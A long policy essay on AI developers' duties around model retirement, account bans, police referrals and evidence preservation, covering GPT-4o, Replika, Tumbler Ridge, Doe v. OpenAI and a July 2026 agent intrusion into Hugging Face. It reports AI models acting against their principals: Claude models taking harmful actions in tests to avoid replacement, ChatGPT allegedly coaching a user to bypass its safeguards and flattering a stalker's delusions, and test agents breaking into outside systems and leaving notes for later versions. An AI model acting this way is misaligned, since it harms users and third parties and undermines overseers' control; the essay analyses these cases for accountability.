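On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI's tests had found that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

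Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI was testing a safety router that switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder noted that Turley's description was broader than the September announcement because it covered any sensitive or emotional topic, not just acute distress. On 3 October OpenAI said it had improved the faster GPT-5 Instant at handling distress and would send these messages to it.

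Rerouting was the most precise of the four interventions. Users kept GPT-4o for fiction, work and small talk, and lost it only for messages where a bad answer could do the most harm. OpenAI had also announced the plan in advance. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that some adults complained the company was treating them like children. That complaint is stronger when the conversation is about grief for a parent than when it is about suicide, so it mattered that OpenAI quietly widened the routing from messages showing distress to emotional ones.

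Disclosure was the weak point of the rerouting. In August, Altman had promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Seven weeks later, OpenAI was switching models mid-conversation and leaving it to users to ask, which someone in distress is unlikely to do. There is a case for discretion, because a visible label might make a vulnerable person feel watched or teach people to rephrase messages to avoid being rerouted. But a small line under the answer could name the model without giving the reason for the switch. A doctor, relative or court reading the conversation later could then see which system wrote each answer.

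### Retirement with fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its first reason was that newer models now had more warmth, better support for creative work and more settings for tone, which users had missed in August 2025. Its second was that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

The 0.1 percent figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. Willison puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1 percent of that would be 700,000 people. ChatGPT had fewer daily users than weekly ones, so this is only a rough upper estimate for that time. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so its share among those who could was higher.

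Still, OpenAI was entitled to retire the model, because running an old model occupies expensive computers and a chat subscription is not a promise to run one version for ever. But fifteen days is not "plenty of notice" for someone who has used a model daily for over a year. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers had until 3 April, or 64 days, to keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. Companies need time to rebuild their tools, but OpenAI evidently could have kept the model running for longer.

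OpenAI gave no safety reason for the retirement. If it had believed that GPT-4o was hurting people, it should have said so, because danger can justify short notice and because former users would then know to reconsider what the model had told them. Without such a claim, the retirement was an ordinary product decision, and convenience is a poor reason to give users short notice.

OpenAI's tone didn't help either. Wu says that it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch, and that a member of its technical staff later wrote publicly that he hoped the model "dies soon".

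### What happened to Replika's users

The best evidence of how sudden changes to a chatbot affect people comes from Replika, an AI companion app. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

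*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of such attachments. In the first, 101 Replika users from Reddit rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. In the second, 120 users imagined losing various things for good and rated how much they would mourn each one. On a 100-point scale, they rated Replika at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47.

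The third study looked at the real event. It used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Positive posts rose from 24 a day before the change to 60 a day after it, while negative posts rose from 23 to 141. The share of posts containing terms associated with poor mental health rose from 0.13 percent (four posts) to 0.65 percent (63 posts). There was no similar turn towards negativity in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update.

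These posts come from people who chose to write, and angry customers write more than contented ones. The software also overcounted grief. Of 100 posts it labelled sad, the researchers found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing their Replika. The change plainly upset many users, and some reported serious distress, but the study can't show how many of Replika's users became ill.

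The fourth study, an experiment, is more useful for deciding what a developer should do. In it, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those whose companion turned cold and rejected them scored 51 for mourning, while those who read the same story but could return to the original companion scored 39. The option clearly helped, but mourning stayed above the 16 points reported by people who had the same option when nothing about the companion had changed. When the update was harmless, offering a way back made people mourn slightly more, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden difference.

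Improvements can also hurt users. In the last study, 302 users imagined either no change, a companion with better language skills, or a more capable companion that could now talk to thousands of people and love hundreds of them at once. The three groups scored 14, 21 and 40, respectively. This may help explain why people who missed GPT-4o were so little consoled when OpenAI described GPT-5 as its most advanced model. Both experiments measured imagined reactions, which can be stronger or weaker than real ones.

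The option to return to an earlier model may help users only if they can rely on it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who thought a change might be reversible got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves found more closure. OpenAI created similar uncertainty in August 2025, when it restored GPT-4o and said it would watch usage to decide how long to keep it.

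### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users who protested under the hashtag #keep4o valued the model both as a companion and as a tool. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from the nine days around the model's removal in August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

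Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to mention users' rights (28 percent against 15 percent), but not significantly more likely to express grief. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided part of the anger by letting people decide when to switch, even if it still retired the model eventually. The evidence is limited because the posts came from only 381 accounts and the association may not be causal.

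Wu studied the campaign over a longer period, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 27,600 of the posts contained a specific demand. Of these, 46 percent were demands for OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility; 42 percent were for access to GPT-4o; 12 percent were for a fair transition, with adequate notice or replacements; and 1 percent were for compensation or another remedy.

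An AI model, GPT-4o mini, did the sorting, and Wu has so far completed only part of the checks on its accuracy. People who use a protest hashtag are also not typical of ChatGPT's users. The ranking of demands is still informative because the most common demand was for an explanation, which OpenAI could have given without running the old model any longer.

Neither study measured anyone's health. According to *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026), such a loss may be hard to bear because it is sudden and complete, it happens to all users at once, and friends and relatives rarely recognise the grief as legitimate. Other researchers see the attachment itself as the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. On that view, the protests were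 a reason to retire GPT-4o.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Several families think OpenAI kept GPT-4o for too long. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued the company. They allege that the model encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, concerning four suicides and three people who say they suffered serious psychological harm. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

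These are allegations, and proving what caused a suicide is difficult. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so his parents' complaint is about GPT-4o as it normally behaved. If they are right, OpenAI's April rollback replaced a very sycophantic version with one that was still dangerous for some people.

The lawsuits also weaken the case for simply giving attached users what they want. The warmth that people praised in #keep4o posts may be hard to separate from the agreeableness that the families blame. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because nobody else is there could be harmed by continuing, but also by losing it suddenly. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August without new safeguards, it addressed the risk of sudden loss but neglected the risk of continued use. The September router handled both risks better, which makes it more regrettable that OpenAI introduced it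 so quietly.

### Notice and phasing

Longer notice is the simplest improvement, and other retirements show that it is feasible. In its retirement schedule, *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released Claude models. OpenAI also gave longer notice later in 2026.

| Retirement | Notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | none |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days |
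| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT, June 2026 | 30 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the API, November 2026 | 61 days |
| GPT-4o in business customers' custom GPTs, April 2026 | 64 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT, August 2026 | 90 days |
| Claude Opus 3 on the API, January 2026 | 189 days |

When a model is dangerous, giving notice before withdrawing it leaves people at risk, because they can keep using it until the deadline. A developer can reduce that risk by limiting use in stages. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats, at first to two hours a day and then to less.

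Four weeks is a long time to continue the chats if they are as harmful as the company's critics believe, but a short time for a teenager to adjust to losing a confidant. The compromise seems reasonable because it ended the riskiest use, many hours a day, first and left time for parents or a counsellor to step in. It is less certain whether tapering softens the loss, since De Freitas and colleagues tested a way back to the old companion rather than a gradual withdrawal. Replika could have tried something similar to tapering in 2023. The Italian regulator was concerned about minors, so the company could have closed the feature to anyone whose age it hadn't confirmed and warned adults before changing anything for them.

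### Keeping the conversations and the model

ChatGPT users can download their conversations, so they can keep a copy in case a model disappears or OpenAI suspends their account. How much this comforts them depends on what they think they have lost. After an app called Soulmate closed, some users rebuilt their companion on another service, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai discusses. Many #keep4o users considered this impossible. One wrote that a companion called Rui was not himself without GPT-4o, even in the same app with the same history.

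Exported conversations could also help preserve evidence if each answer were labeled with the name and version of the model that produced it. A family would then have its own copy and would not have to rely only on the developer or a court order to preserve records. But someone would still have to keep the model to test how it would have answered a slightly different question.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. The company's reasons include the interests of users and researchers and, more speculatively, the possibility that models have interests of their own. Another reason is safety, because some Claude models took harmful actions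 in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the company for going further than any other AI developer he had seen, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models.

Users can't go back to a retired model just because its developer has stored the weights. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model remains available to all paying subscribers, and to software developers on request, but the company doesn't promise to do the same for other models. OpenAI could have offered GPT-4o on similar terms, with the safety router still in place. Some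 campaigners wanted OpenAI to publish the weights instead, which would have ruled out any later correction.

Stored weights are more useful to investigators than to users, because a court or an independent tester needs the old model only for a few weeks. They would also need the system prompt and other settings, and the developer would have to give them access. Anthropic's promise leaves open whether a "publicly released model" includes every update to it. The version of GPT-4o that flattered people in April 2025 was fully deployed for about three days. Developers should also keep such short-lived versions, since they usually withdraw a version that quickly only when something has gone wrong with it.

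## Suspending and reading accounts: ChatGPT after threats of violence

OpenAI can change a model for everyone without reading anyone's messages, but before it can ban a user for planning violence, someone has to read that user's private conversations and judge whether the person is serious.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT accounts. Automated systems scan what users write and flag possible violations. Trained staff then read the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation, and look for patterns in the account over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case on for deeper investigation, which may end with a report to the police.

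This process went wrong at different points in two cases. OpenAI banned a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, without telling the police, and nearly eight months later she killed eight people. In San Francisco, a woman alleges that OpenAI banned her stalker, restored his access the next day, and did nothing when she asked for help.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who over several days had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to notify the police, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Edelson, a law firm that is suing OpenAI, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that some of the employees wanted to alert the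 police, but the company's leadership decided against it. OpenAI banned the account.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

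OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack and gave it information about the banned account. Officials in British Columbia later questioned why the company had not mentioned the flagged chats in a meeting with them the day after the shooting.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the June decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February. She wrote that staff had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

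It is hard to know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. This history makes OpenAI's silence more serious, because officers could have combined a tip with what they already knew, while OpenAI's reviewers saw only the chats. It also makes it less certain that a tip would have helped, because the police already had reasons to worry about her and had not been able to stop her.

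### What the ban left open

Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed her, and the company found the new account only after her name became public. It then passed the account to the police.

In the lawsuits that followed, some plaintiffs claim that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that after a run of cautious answers she wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

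That may be a good answer to the claim about the updates, but it also shows that she was still using ChatGPT months after the June ban. If she did move to a competitor, nobody there would have known about the ban.

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The model's safeguards therefore often worked, but OpenAI's systems also had a great deal of evidence that something was wrong, even if no single message contained a plan. A person who keeps asking after hundreds of refusals deserves a closer look than one who asks once, and a developer can easily count refusals without anyone reading the messages.

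ChatGPT did not always refuse, either. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two investigations by Mother Jones. According to the magazine, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it.

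A ban closes one account but doesn't make the person less dangerous, and it can prevent OpenAI from seeing what she does next. It can also cut users off from their own conversations, including harmless ones, and OpenAI doesn't promise them a copy in either of its published descriptions of its enforcement. A wrongly banned user may need those conversations to contest the decision. OpenAI could let banned users download their history, except for anything that would help someone build a weapon.

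### The new threshold and the apology

Before the shooting, OpenAI's policy was that it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, the company had changed this to say that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The more important change is in how staff apply those words. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now recognise that a user may be about to commit an attack without ever discussing its target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

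O'Leary also wrote that the company had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in place by then, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned for violence and reported any that now qualified. She doesn't mention such a check. It would have been a small job for a company that scans the messages of hundreds of millions of people, because its staff had already read those accounts. Any developer that lowers its threshold for telling the police should recheck the accounts it recently banned for violence.

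OpenAI promised the Canadian government a direct contact for the police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

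### Doe v. OpenAI

Reviewers upheld the automatic flag at Tumbler Ridge but overruled the one in the San Francisco case. The San Francisco details come from Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint that a woman using the name Jane Doe filed on 9 April 2026. No court has tested these allegations. Doe has not seen the man's chat logs and relies on material he sent her and on emails to OpenAI on which he secretly copied her.

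The man was her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. Doe alleges that months of heavy use of GPT-4o convinced him that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him to see a professional, he replied that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also had it write dozens of reports about her in the style of psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96 percent and her a score of 26 percent. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

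On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told him that it was deactivating his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day the company replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the decision and would consider no further appeals. The next day it restored his access, apologised and said it had deactivated the account by mistake.

His paid subscription was not restored immediately, so he wrote again and included a link to one of the reports, which had Doe's full name in its title. On 31 August OpenAI's safety team answered as if he had an ordinary login problem and offered to help. He replied that he needed help "VERY FAST" in "a matter of life or death". Doe alleges that OpenAI then restored his subscription and placed no restrictions on the account.

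On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She named the man, gave his email address, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day that it was reviewing her message, which it called "extremely serious and troubling". She says she heard nothing more. Over the following weeks the man left her threatening voicemails, sent her and her family a death threat he had encoded with ChatGPT, and texted her "Who is going to kill you?"

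Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts covering bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He was found unfit to stand trial. On 8 April a court ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time, and Doe sued the next day.

OpenAI responded on 10 April that it was reviewing the filing and had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). If Doe's allegations are true, it took five months and a lawsuit for her to get the suspension she had requested.

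### What the reviewers could have known

Doe's lawyers argue that the man's arrest confirmed that the August ban was correct, but that doesn't quite follow. He had filled his account with material on breathing and asphyxiation, including a document on "aerosol mechanics", and a program that screens for chemical weapons could easily flag such material as a threat by mistake. The reviewer who restored the account may have been right that it had nothing to do with weapons.

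The complaint is also unclear about what the reviewer could see. Its introduction lists a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" among the contents of the account at the time of the review. But Doe knows of that title from a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored his access. He may have started the conversation during those weeks.

Even so, a reviewer who read the account in context would probably have found the reports about Doe. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited harassment and the profiling of private individuals, so the reports violated them regardless of the truth about weapons. Most likely, the reviewer checked only whether the automatic flag was correct. When staff overturn a flag on an account with other signs of danger, they should also check whether the account breaks a different rule.

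The November failure is harder to excuse. Doe was an identifiable victim who offered documents and was willing to talk. Her report was much stronger evidence than an automatic flag, and it arrived less than three months after OpenAI had banned and restored the same man. OpenAI was right not to ban him based on her report alone, since people can file false reports to get an enemy banned, but it could have suspended his account for a few days and read his chats.

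### Choosing a response

OpenAI's policies, mainly its April 2026 statement and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, set out the steps below.

| Step | OpenAI's published threshold | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or limited access | A violation, with the response depending on severity, repetition and the law | The user |
| Ban | A "bannable offense", including use of ChatGPT to help commit violence | The user |
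| Notice to parents | Possible acute distress in a teenager with a linked account | The parents |
| Notice to a trusted contact (planned as of April 2026) | An adult who has named a contact may need support | The contact |
| Report to police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | The police |
| Warning to the person threatened | None given | Nobody |

The thresholds should depend on how much harm a mistake does and how easily OpenAI can undo it. A short suspension is easy to reverse, so a credible flag or a detailed complaint should be enough to justify one, provided a person reads the account within days. OpenAI could also have used a narrower restriction, stopping the man from generating reports about Doe but leaving the rest of his account working, although that would have done little about his delusions.

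A permanent ban should require an established violation, but it needs less certainty than a police report because losing access to a chatbot is much less serious than having armed officers at the door. OpenAI's decision to ban Van Rootselaar without reporting her was therefore consistent in principle, but it misjudged the risk to others.

The word "imminent" made that judgment harder. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so a reviewer in June who asked whether violence was about to happen could honestly have answered no. Imminence is a sensible test for an emergency call, but a poor test for whether to tell anyone outside the company about a threat. For a credible threat with no date, OpenAI could contact a police unit that handles threat assessment and let it decide whether to visit, call the family or do nothing. The direct contact OpenAI promised Canada would make this easier.

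Warning the person threatened is a separate step, because the police may not tell them. OpenAI will often have only a name and no way to reach them. A warning also reveals what the user wrote in private, and it can terrify someone over an angry fantasy. Warning seems justified when the target is identifiable and the user has begun to act, for example by contacting or following them. OpenAI could then say that it had found a threat and told the police, without handing over the conversation. Doe already knew she was in danger and mainly needed OpenAI to suspend the account, answer her and keep the chats that could support her case.

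### When the flag is wrong

Most people who write about violence to a chatbot are writing thrillers, studying history, asking about the news or venting, not planning violence. OpenAI has argued that if it refers users to the police too often, officers turning up unannounced could distress young people. The company had an interest in making that argument after Tumbler Ridge, but it is right about the risk.

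Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. An automated system flags all 500, but also flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 500,000 people. Human reviewers then clear 99 percent of those harmless users, leaving about 5,000 alongside the 500 dangerous ones. If the company reported everyone who remained, about ten out of eleven police visits would be to the wrong person.

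These numbers are invented, but real attackers are rare enough that any similar system will have the same difficulty. Better detection helps, as does using evidence that seldom exists for harmless users, such as repeated attempts after refusals, a new account opened after a ban, or a complaint from a named victim. There was evidence of this kind against both Van Rootselaar and Doe's stalker.

Reading the conversations is also a harm in itself, and the automated scan covers users who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI has reasonable protections, limiting what its reviewers can see and binding them to confidentiality, but users can't check them. If people expect that sharing a dark thought with ChatGPT will bring the police, some who need help will stop mentioning such thoughts, and ChatGPT won't be able to direct them to help.

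### How often do companies get it wrong?

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for user data, but not the number of bans, appeals or cases in which OpenAI itself went to the police. Between January and June 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for data other than the content of conversations, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. All three figures had roughly doubled or tripled since the previous half-year, when OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

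Anthropic publishes more about its bans. Between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but only 3.5 percent of bans led to an appeal.

These figures don't give an error rate. Many of the banned accounts probably belonged to spammers or to people in countries Anthropic doesn't serve, who had little reason to appeal. Other users may have been innocent and given up. But tens of thousands of people did lose access that Anthropic later decided to restore. Neither company's totals show how many bans concerned violence, which matters most here.

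Publishing the number of police referrals each year would take OpenAI little effort and identify nobody. Without such a figure, the public can't tell whether OpenAI's new criteria produce ten reports a year or ten thousand. The figure would be more useful if police were willing to share how many of the referrals they judged worth following up.

### Reasons and appeals

Users can appeal OpenAI's decisions, and the company promises to reverse any it finds wrong. But it says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons. The messages to Doe's stalker show why that is inadequate. OpenAI named a category, then wrote that it had reviewed the account carefully, then wrote that it had been wrong. It never said what he had done or what had changed overnight. An innocent user would have had no specific allegation to answer, and the stalker, who was dangerous, learned only that complaining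 had worked.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services. Article 17 requires companies that store users' content to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they suspend or terminate an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

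Article 20 also requires online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public, to offer a free internal complaint system. Users must have at least six months after the decision to complain, and the company may not decide complaints by automation alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions aren't binding. Tesla's banned owners lacked roughly these options when they lost self-driving functions.

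It is less certain how far these rights cover a private conversation with a chatbot, because the DSA was written mainly with social networks, marketplaces and similar services in mind. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT among the services it covers and tells users that they may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Articles 20 and 21. Anthropic reports only on certain Claude.ai features that it considers within the law's scope.

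Article 18 of the DSA requires a company that stores users' content to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely to happen in the future, even if they are not imminent. If Van Rootselaar had lived in France and the article had applied to her chats, OpenAI would have found its June 2025 decision much harder to justify.

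### Is there a duty to warn?

American and Canadian law is less settled. In September 2026, Eby blamed OpenAI for 30 new lawsuits, saying the company had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). His province filed its own suit in California later that month. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

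OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to tell the police. It made this argument in a motion filed weeks before the unredacted text became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company denies that it had the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

That duty goes back to Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, which the state's supreme court decided in 1976. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim.

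OpenAI reasonably argues that it is not in a therapist's position. A therapist has training, meets the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people and employs nobody to treat them. From what is publicly known, Van Rootselaar's chats also may not have named a victim. But the families don't need to show that OpenAI owes a duty to everyone affected by every chat. Its staff had read this user's messages, banned her for them and discussed calling the police, so its knowledge was much closer to a therapist's than to a phone company's.

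In a separate case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker when employees have reviewed an account.

If a company's duty begins only when its staff read something, the company could avoid the duty by reading less. Courts could reduce this incentive by also asking whether the company's detection and review were reasonable for a service of its size. One of the claims in Doe's lawsuit is instead negligent entrustment, the usual claim against someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. This claim depends on what OpenAI knew when it gave the account back, so it doesn't require OpenAI to be like a therapist.

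Legislation could settle the question more clearly than lawsuits can. Canadian ministers threatened regulation after the shooting. In September 2026, British Columbia's then attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A reporting law would need its own threshold for when companies must report, and one written soon after a massacre could easily be too low. The law should protect companies that report in good faith and require them to publish how often they report.

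### Who may read the chats afterwards?

OpenAI gave privacy as a reason for not reporting Van Rootselaar and later for not releasing her conversations. When British Columbia announced its lawsuit, Sharma said the company had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). By December the province had attached the complete logs to its complaint, and OpenAI was asking the court to keep them sealed.

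Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal on 3 December. OpenAI had relied on the continuing police investigation, British Columbia privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Users' conversations may therefore lack the legal protection that email has, though she did not rule that the Act never protects chats.

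The privacy interest was weak because the user was dead and much of the material was already in the press. The families also needed it to find out what OpenAI had known. OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs quoted her chats selectively, and the best remedy for that is to let people read the rest. Corley protected people who could still be hurt by allowing the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and references to living people.

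The same reasoning wouldn't support opening the logs of a living user whom OpenAI banned by mistake. That person's conversations should stay private unless a court needs them, and then only the relevant parts should become public. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Corley gave the two sides 14 days to propose which parts of the complete logs should stay sealed. Courts have sometimes also decided how long a company must keep such chats.

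## Keeping records and admitting outside investigators: OpenAI after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. During the testing, about 700 of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

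Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so these agents were not a released product either.

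The case is still relevant to what happens to evidence after an incident, because OpenAI had a degree of control that developers of released products often lack. It owned the model, the servers and the logs, and could copy or switch off almost anything without asking a customer. If records went missing even under these conditions, they will be harder to keep when a system runs in other people's cars or offices.

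### What fifteen states told OpenAI to keep

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and her counterparts in 14 other states wrote to Sam Altman, asking OpenAI to preserve everything that might be relevant. Their letter lists eleven categories of material, which cover:

- the intrusion, how OpenAI discovered it, and what the company had since found out or said publicly about it
- the unreleased model that took part
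- earlier cases in which OpenAI's models entered other people's systems or used login details they had found, and any notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves
- past and current tests of the same kind, and the safety rules for all model testing
- concerns that anyone had raised about safeguards, and the staff who knew about any of these matters.

The attorneys general want "all materials relating in any way" to the subject of each category. OpenAI therefore can't delete agents' transcripts, internal messages about the break-in or drafts of its public statements. It also has to stop automatic deletion, which could otherwise erase logs after a fixed period without anyone deciding to destroy them.

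The letter doesn't mention retraining or overwriting, but the category on the unreleased model affects both. A developer can retrain the model as much as it likes if it copies the weights first, but saving the retrained model over the old file destroys the version that took part in the incident. The same applies to the test environment and the monitoring software, which OpenAI needed to improve quickly. On this reading, the letter lets a developer fix anything as long as it keeps the old version.

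OpenAI seems to have handled the model itself well. It told Wijk and colleagues that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. This removed the danger. It also preserved the evidence, provided the encrypted copy is intact and someone holds the key.

The attorneys general also told OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until it showed that it could run the tests in a controlled way. That was reasonable a few weeks after the tests had led to a break-in, but rerunning the model under similar conditions is one of the best ways to find out why it behaved as it did. Any agreement to resume testing should start with supervised reruns for investigators.

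The letter is a request, not a court order. It warns that failing to preserve the material could lead to spoliation sanctions, the penalties courts can impose on a party that loses or destroys evidence.

### The evidence that was already gone

The letter came too late for some records, which OpenAI had erased before the break-in. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal software service. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages that agents had been leaving there. OpenAI approved new tests the next day, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

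Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch. An agent is believed to have first gained administrator access to the service on 26 June, and for the period from then until 6 July, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

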